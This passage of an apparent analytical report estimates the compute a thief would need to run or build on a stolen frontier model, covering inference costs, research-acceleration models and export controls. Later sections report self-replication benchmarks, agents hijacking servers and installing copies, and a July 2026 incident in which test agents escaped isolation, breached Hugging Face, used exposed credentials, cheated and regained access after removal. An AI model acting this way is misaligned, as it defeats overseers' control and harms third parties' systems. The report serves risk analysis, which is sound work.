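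The benefit is also smaller on older chips. The H200 has no circuits for calculating directly in Kimi K3's compact format, so it has to convert the weights as it works. The Hugging Face user blamed this conversion for the speed of 16.8 tokens per second.

Distilling the stolen model into a smaller one can save much more memory. A model with 100 billion parameters at half a byte each would need 50 gigabytes and fit on a single H100. But the thief first has to use the stolen model to generate the training text. Lambda ran Kimi K3 on 16 B200s and got 298 tokens per second across 32 requests. At that rate, generating a billion tokens would take 39 days and cost about $127,000 at Nebius' price of $8.50 per chip-hour. Moonshot's own service charges $15,000 for a billion tokens of output, plus a fee for input. The difference again shows how much a small operator loses by lacking scale, though better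 software would narrow it.

The smaller model then has to match the original on the tasks that matter to the thief. Goemans and colleagues cite a model with only 4 billion parameters that performed about as well as OpenAI's much larger o3-mini after researchers gave it a more elaborate way of combining its attempts at an answer. But those extra attempts use compute, so a longer running time offsets some of the memory saved. Success on test questions with clear answers is also weak evidence that a model can do months of AI research. A distilled model would probably suit fraud or routine hacking better, because the thief can train it for a narrow set of skills.

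### What different thieves would need

Running even one agent on a model of Kimi K3's size takes eight B300 or 16 H200 GPUs, at roughly $76 to $86 an hour. The same GPUs could serve perhaps twenty agents at little extra cost. The number of GPUs needed grows in proportion to the model's size, so a model ten times as large would need about 80 B300s to run at all.

A criminal group that wanted a team of 300 agents would need about 100 modern accelerators at the Kimi K3 rate, which would cost $950 an hour. RAND's upper bound of $1 million for one crime-syndicate operation would pay for about six weeks on those accelerators. With H200s, which run 1.4 agents per chip, the group would need more than 200. With well-tuned software and a somewhat smaller model, it might manage with one or two servers and keep going for months. A successful criminal business could afford any of these options if somebody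 would rent it the machines.

A national programme would need far more computing power because it would aim to run a large part of a country's research or cyber operations. At the Kimi K3 rate, 10,000 accelerators could run about 30,000 agents at once, and 100,000 could run about 300,000. Renting 100,000 accelerators would cost between $2 billion and $8.3 billion a year. Nvidia's benchmark figures imply that 100,000 GB300s would draw about 94 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. If the agents were doing AI research, many of those chips would have to run experiments instead of agents.

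## How much computing does it take to turn a stolen model into faster AI research?

Progress in AI depends on researchers' work and on compute. Researchers think of changes to a model's design, data or training method, and they need compute to test those changes and train the next model. A stolen model that can do AI research supplies only the work. The thief immediately gains the equivalent of a large research staff, but has to run it on the accelerators they already have.

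Testing one new way to filter training data takes two small training runs, one with the filter and one without, so testing a thousand filters would take a thousand pairs of runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes this experimental compute from the inference compute that runs the AI researchers and the training compute that turns their discoveries into a new model. A shortage of any of these three kinds of compute could slow progress, as could a shortage of people if the model can do only part of the research.

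More or better researchers can get more out of the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that researchers can choose experiments more carefully and try ideas on small models first. Sceptics reply that researchers must eventually test the ideas in large, expensive experiments, which extra thinking can't replace.

### Trading researchers for chips

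Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can stand in for another, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu apply it to AI companies. In slightly simpler notation, it is:

R = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is the total research input, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour (human or AI), and a is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, compute sets a ceiling on research input, however much labour the thief adds. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a), which has no ceiling but gives diminishing returns to extra labour.

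The table shows the research input of a thief with a tenth of the victim's compute, as a multiple of the victim's before the victim automated any research. Labour and compute have equal weight. "Original labour" means the amount of labour the victim had before that automation.

| Elasticity (σ) | Original labour | 100 times the original labour | 100 times the labour, with half the thief's compute running the model |
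|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 27 | 26 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the stolen model hardly helps, because the thief's research input cannot exceed twice the thief's compute, or 0.2, and a thief with ordinary staff is already close to that ceiling. At an elasticity of 1, the model raises the thief's research input tenfold, to well above the victim's starting point. At an elasticity of 2, the shortage of chips barely matters.

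In Whitfill and Wu's model, doubling research input may increase the rate of improvement less than twofold, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work.

### AI researchers use the same chips

The last column of the table accounts for the compute that the AI researchers use. At an elasticity of 0.5, a thief who gave them half the chips would do worse than one who used human researchers, because humans leave all the chips free for experiments. If half the thief's chips can run 100 times the original labour, the best split gives the AI researchers only about 2% of the chips at an elasticity of 0.5, half at 1, and nearly all at 2.

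The formula also implies that if AI does almost all the labour, doubling the thief's chips doubles the research input at any elasticity, because the thief can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. A thief with a tenth of the victim's chips therefore gets a tenth of the victim's research input if both run the same model equally well. A high elasticity would let the thief do far more research than before the theft, but would not help it overtake a victim using the same model on ten times the hardware. The thief might still make more than a tenth of the victim's progress, because the victim's larger number of researchers would duplicate more work.

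A thief's agents could quickly run short of computing power for experiments. A thief with 100,000 H200s, for example, might use half to run the model and half for experiments. At 1.4 agents per chip, the H200 rate in Artificial Analysis' benchmark, the first 50,000 chips would run 70,000 agents. An H200 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training, and large training runs often achieve around 40% of that maximum. In two months, the other 50,000 chips could carry out about 10^26 operations, enough for 1,000 experiments of 10^23 operations each, or one for every 70 agents. If experiments of 10^20 operations were informative enough, each agent could run about 14.

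### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from how much compute per employee OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by buying far more compute per employee, compute can probably substitute for researchers easily. Their estimate was 2.58.

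Their alternative version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. These experiments have become more expensive even as the price of compute has fallen, because the largest models have grown so much. The estimated elasticity drops to −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

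For the thief with a tenth of the compute and 100 times the labour, an elasticity of 2.58 implies a research input 33 times the victim's starting level. An elasticity of zero implies 0.1 times the victim's starting level if the thief tries to build models as large as the victim's. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between these two estimates. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts included staff who do no research. They also had no figures for research compute, so they relied on one news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the lower estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

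The elasticity also affects whether research can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, which is often called a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that with an elasticity below 1, this would happen only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. They consider that condition fairly implausible, because if it held, human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI labour.

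If the elasticity is higher, the outcome depends on whether AI labour grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of discoveries. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for the relevant ratio in three areas of AI research. A ratio above 1 means acceleration. They call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed.

### Would the shortage bind early or late?

Much of the argument over compute bottlenecks relies on estimates from other industries. Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argued that a similar value would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note he describes as rough.

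Davidson calculates, for each elasticity, how fast an AI company could progress with unlimited, superhumanly clever researchers and its present stock of chips. At 0.7, it could progress at most about six times as fast as today. He finds this limit implausibly low, because such researchers could have better ideas, run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. He prefers a range of about 0.83 to 1. At 0.83, the ceiling is about 32 times today's pace, and it makes little difference until labour has grown by several factors of ten.

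He also doubts that the manufacturing figures apply. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by perhaps a factor of two, while automated research could change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure only the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Longer-run estimates tend to be higher, perhaps because firms learn to reorganise around whatever they have plenty of, and AI researchers might do so in days.

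Davidson's main objection to a fixed limit is that research needs experiments, not compute as such. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. A sceptic could answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that the number of those would not increase. Davidson replies that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could a decade ago, because training runs grew faster than the supply of compute, yet progress in algorithms didn't slow down. This is a good reason to doubt an elasticity near zero, though companies also hired many more researchers during that decade.

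A thief would reach the ceiling sooner than Davidson's argument suggests. At an elasticity of 0.83, a victim who kept all its compute and multiplied its labour by 100 would have about 6 times its original research input, compared with 10 times at an elasticity of 1. A thief with the same labour and a tenth of the compute would have about 1.0 times the victim's original input at 0.83, compared with 3.2 times at 1. The thief is closer to the limit because it starts with far more researchers per chip. Even with unlimited labour, it couldn't exceed 3.2 times the victim's original input at an elasticity of 0.83.

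Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute (what the chips can achieve with better methods) at least 100,000-fold in less than a year. A lower figure would still be alarming if the thief were a state. His note gives stronger reasons to reject very low elasticities than to be confident that the true value is close to 1.

Past innovations give some support to the view that research can progress with modest compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute went into developing each one. It found that a cap equal to eight H100s would still have allowed about half of them. But among the innovations that used significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Because the catalogue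 covers only successes, it also leaves out ideas that looked promising on a few chips and then failed at scale.

Some techniques improve efficiency much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the invented example of a method that improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a run of 10^20 operations but by 4 times in a run of 10^25. If companies measure such gains while their training runs are growing, they will overestimate the gains that better algorithms would bring on a fixed number of chips. Davidson thinks the error is small, because companies probably compare methods every few months, before their runs have grown much. A thief whose training runs stayed a tenth the size of the victim's would get less benefit from the same techniques year after year.

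### A real test inside Anthropic

The best evidence on what AI labour adds to a well-equipped laboratory comes from Anthropic, where METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

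The figure of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, used the formula's middle case to estimate how much extra labour it would take to double the overall pace of progress. A model's capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). If labour and experiments matter equally,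 labour then has to rise by the square of that, or roughly four to nine times. Allowing for discoveries getting harder, she puts the present figure at around ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

Getting only twice the progress from ten times the labour would be a poor result for a thief who is short of chips. At an elasticity of 1 with equal weights, a thief with ten times the labour and a tenth of the compute that the victim had before automation would do the same amount of research as the victim did then. That might still be a great improvement for the thief. But Cotra assumed an elasticity of 1, so the agreement between her estimate and the staff's reports is weak evidence for that value.

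The contribution of AI labour may also be smaller than METR thinks. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. If Anthropic increased compute in proportion to productivity, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. He models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With those exponents, the thief with ten times the labour and a tenth of the compute would reach about 1.3 times the victim's original pace. The full record of what Anthropic did isn't public, so his argument relies on its incentives.

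The pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Improvement in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, perhaps only because the company adopted the same kind of training later. If so, automated researchers contributed much less to Anthropic's speedup, and a thief could expect less from them too.

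Progress also appears to have sped up at OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's measurements of how badly 13 of its models predict text from its own codebase. Since early 2026, this measure has been falling about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. The trend alone doesn't show how much of the speedup came from AI researchers, human researchers or larger training runs.

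### The size of recent training runs

A thief who wants to build a successor to the stolen model also needs compute for the main training run, which may be smaller than many people assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that recent gains in capabilities had come mainly from better algorithms. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

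Under the same assumptions, 10^26 operations would take 10,000 H200s about nine and a half months, or 100,000 of them about a month. At $5.40 per chip-hour, Nebius' price in late 2026, renting the chips would cost about $375 million. Many states or a large technology company could afford this, but a criminal group probably couldn't.

The figure is a limited guide to what a thief would need. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more, since the figure applies only to "most" models. The total for a finished model also leaves out the experiments that led to its training recipe. Anthropic could train with so little compute because it had good algorithms, and a thief who took only the weights would lack many of them.

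Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, expects AI to do more of the work on algorithms, so capabilities could improve faster even if training runs hardly grow. A thief would then need a smaller training run, but would still have to find the better algorithms, which takes experiments.

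### How close full automation is

Companies disagree about how far AI has already sped up their research. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually strong results of one new model to more compute and organisational investment. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in recent gains.

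Anthropic has gone further towards automation, but its code output has grown much faster than its models have improved. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people.

Until AI can do all of the research, the tasks that still need people can delay the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of interdependent tasks, some of which only humans can do. A more efficient AI provides more labour for the tasks it can already do, while a more capable AI leaves fewer tasks to people. A thief with few skilled staff would depend more on capability, because extra copies of a model still couldn't do the tasks that the model can't do.

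AI may soon take over the remaining human tasks. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean roughly that a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

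METR's assessment was the largest single reason for the change, so much of its uncertainty carries over to the forecast. Lifland and colleagues also tried other methods, including extending Anthropic's figures on the share of research tasks that AI completes. Most of these methods gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but they aren't fully independent, because several rely on data from the same company.

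### The theft in *AI 2027*

Some of the same forecasters had already imagined a thief with less compute than its victim. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a race between OpenBrain, an American company, and a Chinese state-backed project. In early 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that has tripled OpenBrain's pace of algorithmic progress.

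In the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute and OpenBrain about 20%. The scenario's compute forecast puts the world total at the equivalent of about 100 million H100s by the end of 2027, so 12% would be 12 million. In the same forecast, a leading company could by then run about a million superhuman AI researchers at 50 times human speed on only 6% of its compute. A thief with as much compute as China could easily run the stolen model, and would be limited mainly by how many experiments it could carry out.

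The formula gives a rough idea of how much the theft would help. Suppose China puts half of its compute into the project, giving it 30% as much as OpenBrain. Without Agent-2, but with as many researchers as OpenBrain had originally, its research input at an elasticity of 1 would be about 0.55 times OpenBrain's original level. With Agent-2, it would be about 0.9 times that level, or 30% of the 3 times that OpenBrain gets from the same model. If China pooled all of its compute, its research input would be about 0.77 times that level without Agent-2 and 1.8 times with it. Pooling its chips would therefore help the project about as much as the theft, and doing both would more than triple its research input.

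Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to around 75%. But if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is speeding up research there by a factor of about 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later. They also think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and might get the weights as well. A thief with both would still have fewer chips than its victim, but would waste less computing power rediscovering what the victim already knew.

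## Could autonomous agents obtain computing for themselves?

A thief who owns accelerators can keep autonomous agents running on some of them indefinitely. Agents would have to find their own chips if nobody supplied them, for example if a thief started a stolen model on one rented server, told it to spread and left it alone, or if a model escaped from the company that built it. They would also have to find more chips whenever someone shut down a machine they were using.

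If agents could reliably obtain compute for themselves, it would be a much weaker barrier to using stolen models. A criminal group that couldn't afford 100 accelerators, or couldn't find a provider willing to rent them, could have the model look for compute instead.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that a leading model acting on its own would first have to copy its weights out of the developer's systems or recreate them. Theft removes this obstacle because the thief already has the weights.

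An escaping model would also need a reason to spread. A thief could instruct it to, but the evidence on whether models would try on their own is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found no sign of models trying to replicate spontaneously. But *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested 21 agents in reconstructions of real workplaces, and more than half tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computer cluster.

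### METR's threat model and what has changed

In November 2024, METR published its "rogue replication" threat model. According to Air and colleagues, METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Replicating agents would get hold of machines and install copies of themselves, and each copy would do the same. Defenders would have to disable every copy because they could not stop them all from one place.

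The size of a population of self-copying agents would depend on how many new copies each copy made, on average, before someone removed it. Epidemiologists use a similar number for infections. If a copy tries to copy itself n times and each attempt succeeds with probability p, it leaves n × p successors on average. With two successors each, a single copy has about 1,000 descendants in the tenth generation, but with an average of half a successor each, the population dies out. Growth also stops when the agents run out of machines they can break into or afford.

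Since 2024, developers have given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies, even as models have become much better at it. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy originally listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases. Anthropic still examines "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" as a pathway to harm in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model.

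### What RepliBench measured

AISI's *RepliBench*, from 2025, is the most systematic test of the separate skills. AISI identified the abilities that replication would require and kept dividing them until each was small enough to test. The result was 20 families of tasks in four categories. The agents worked in a sealed environment, with simulated cloud providers and payment services where possible.

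| What an agent must do | Example of a task | How leading models did in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | Copy a model to another server despite security measures | Struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Obtain money and compute | Open a cloud account; pass an identity check | Good at using providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency; sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money; failed the identity check completely |
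| Install copies on new machines | Set up a copy that can set up another | Weak |
| Keep the copies running | Coordinate a network of machines | Weak, especially at building a lasting set-up from scratch |

AISI tested seven models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine. This standard is lenient because, if attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten. Nine failures may not matter when an agent is filling in a form, but they could easily alert the owner of a system it is trying to enter.

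On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in sequence undetected. Models remained best at obtaining compute and money and worst at installing and maintaining copies of themselves.

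AISI designed the benchmark mainly to provide evidence that a model can't replicate, since a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't do the whole. A model that passes them all might still fail to put them together. Low scores may also understate what models can do, because some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or skipped parts of a task that seemed unethical.

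### Taking over other people's machines

By 2026, researchers were testing whether agents could complete the whole sequence, from breaking into a server to installing a working AI model on it. In tests by Air and colleagues, who work with Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, the open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused, because a thief could probably train the model not to refuse.

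| Model | Runs | Gained full control of the server | Left a working model on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4 could already break into this server every time but rarely managed to install the model, so almost all of the improvement over the next nine months was in installation, one of the areas where AISI had found models weakest. OpenAI's models also improved, from a 0% success rate with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4.

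In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself through a chain of machines on three continents. The researchers started it on the first machine, and it reached the fourth in 2 hours and 41 minutes without further help. They had rented all four machines and given each target a security flaw.

The targets were easy, each with a single simple flaw and no further defences. The researchers gave the agents the server's address, but the agents had to find the flaw themselves. Each server had accelerators with enough memory for the model, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding such servers that are reachable and open to attack.

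The formula for successors leads to the same conclusion. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 6% to 19% of runs, depending on the target. At 6%, a copy would need to attack about 17 suitable servers to produce one successor. At 81%, the rate for Claude Opus 4.6, it would need only one or two. Time would be a smaller problem than finding servers. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, which would allow hundreds of attempts if there were enough targets.

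Low success rates may also matter less when an agent has many copies. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a self-spreading program controlled by a model that runs on a single GPU. The researchers released it in an isolated network of varied machines. Attempts to break in often failed, but the program kept spreading because other copies continued to attack the difficult targets.

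The models that spread in these experiments were all fairly small. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two H100s, and Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. A stolen model the size of Kimi K3 would take up 13 times as much space as Qwen3.5-122B and need eight B300s or 16 H200s with fast connections between them. Single-GPU servers in different cities would work poorly, because the chips have to exchange data for every token. A thief could distil the stolen model into a smaller one and release that, but the versions that spread most easily would probably be the least capable of AI research.

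### Paying for machines

An agent with money could rent computers instead of breaking into them. At $9.50 per chip-hour, eight B300s cost about $1,800 a day. If they ran 20 agents on a model of Kimi K3's size, each agent would have to earn about $90 a day to cover the rent, and more for the group to grow. A small model would need much less. Air and colleagues put the rent of one A100 at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. An agent that could do paid programming or commit fraud might plausibly earn that much, but none of these tests measured real income.

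Software can already handle the purchase of computing. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) presents a network of software agents designed to pay for their own servers and start new ones after a person sets up the first. Its developers tested the program on replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a server-rental market. The agents rented ordinary servers, which are much cheaper and easier to get than AI accelerators, so the test provides little evidence about whether a provider would rent accelerators to an anonymous customer.

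Identity checks were the clearest obstacle in AISI's 2025 results, though AISI expected models to get much better at passing them as image generation improved. An agent could also avoid the check by taking over the account of a customer who had already passed it. Renting sixteen H200s at $5.40 an hour each would add about $2,100 a day to the customer's bill, which a small company would probably notice quickly but a company renting thousands of chips might not.

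### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 agents used real companies' computers and accounts without permission. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, starting on 8 July agents got onto the internet and looked for solutions to the test, which they thought Hugging Face might have.

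Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of the machines, or "workers", that process datasets for Hugging Face. They gained full control of at least one underlying server and administrator-level access to a connected cluster. They went from a single worker to this level of control in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company had detected the intrusion, revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines, but did not yet know whose model was responsible.

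The agents also used computing at Modal Labs, a cloud company, to launch the attack. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*, wrote that they had compromised a customer's account. But according to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, the customer had put an application online that ran code for anyone, with no login, and the agents stayed inside that customer's container, a walled-off part of a machine. Modal says that they did not breach its platform or affect other customers. The agents therefore got some computing from a cloud company without opening an account or paying, but only what one customer had left open.

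The agents also found login credentials that other people had exposed online. OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four services in connection with the Hugging Face attack. The agents used one to relay traffic and prepare later steps, used another to store data, and only read information from the other two. These cases show that agents can find and use such accounts without being told to, but they are weak evidence that agents could obtain AI compute through stolen accounts, because none involved renting accelerators.

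Inside OpenAI, the agents were harder to remove. On 26 June they gained administrator control of a software-storage service in the company's research network. Staff linked suspicious activity to the test the next day but decided not to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents found another way onto the internet a day later. On 19 July agents running on a different internal model used material left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator access, then took control of a whole cluster in OpenAI's research environment.

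An alert that day led OpenAI to stop the tests and, on 20 July, to connect them with the attack on Hugging Face. By 23 July it had shut down almost all work involving the prototype's model family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype itself.

This is stronger evidence of persistence than RepliBench's simulated tasks, because the agents regained access to real systems after professionals had removed them. But OpenAI supplied the compute for their reasoning throughout. The companies describe the agents using the outside machines to run commands, relay traffic and store data, not to host the model. Hugging Face could protect its own systems but couldn't switch the agents off, and they remained active at OpenAI for about another week.

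The agents were also looking for test answers, not compute, so the fact that they didn't install copies of themselves elsewhere is only weak evidence that they couldn't have. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that developers train models to be very aggressive about solving any problem they are given, and cites METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. An agent that needed more computing power to finish a task might try to get it just as aggressively.

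AISI had a similar incident that month. In 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, partly because it was running the agents itself. Newer models may be more inclined to overstep. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

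Agents used outside computers for several days in July, but not to run a leading model. Running one would have required at least eight modern accelerators in one place, and an owner or provider who didn't notice or object. A small model could keep running on much less, and Palisade's experiments suggest that the main difficulty would be finding enough poorly protected servers with GPUs.

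## Do chip export controls leave a thief short of computing?

If agents can't find suitable machines themselves, a thief has to own, buy or rent accelerators. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China and several other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest rule, the purpose is to limit the computing power Chinese companies can use to develop and run leading models. The restrictions would also limit what China could do with a model it stole.

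### How the controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence, mainly by their "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. Since 2023 exporters to restricted countries have needed a licence for data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and for some weaker ones. The rules also cover the chips TSMC makes in Taiwan, because the United States claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology.

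Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to stay within the limits. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Zakaria's analysis for the newsletter ChinaTalk, explains that the October 2022 rules restricted chips by both arithmetic performance and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but nearly the same arithmetic performance as the originals. BIS closed that loophole in October 2023, and Nvidia offered the H20, with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic performance. In April 2025 BIS began to require a licence for the H20 too. It relented in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

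Other controls limit China's ability to make its own accelerators. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to certain high-bandwidth memory. This fast memory sits beside an accelerator's processor and holds a model's weights while the model runs.

The rules also briefly covered weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS announced that May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026. The control would have done little to stop theft, because a thief would ignore the licence requirement. It would mainly have affected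 where companies could legally keep their weights abroad. Going by what Kaplan wrote about Anthropic's training compute, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would also have fallen below the threshold.

### The rules in December 2026

The largest loosening of the controls began in late 2025, when President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed that it would refuse such sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller ships to American users. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample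 of the chips, and the buyer has to screen anyone who will use them remotely.

*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described H200 deliveries to China as negligible in July, even though more Chinese buyers had US licences. In August, Beijing let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company was thought to be allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

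Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If each chip sold for $30,000, that would be about 80,000 chips. In November the company said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. The January policy appears to remain in place, so sales could restart without a new rule.

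BIS tightened other controls in the same month. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H200s, to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Before this, the controls largely allowed such companies to rent chips abroad. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers, because BIS thinks smugglers route chips through those countries.

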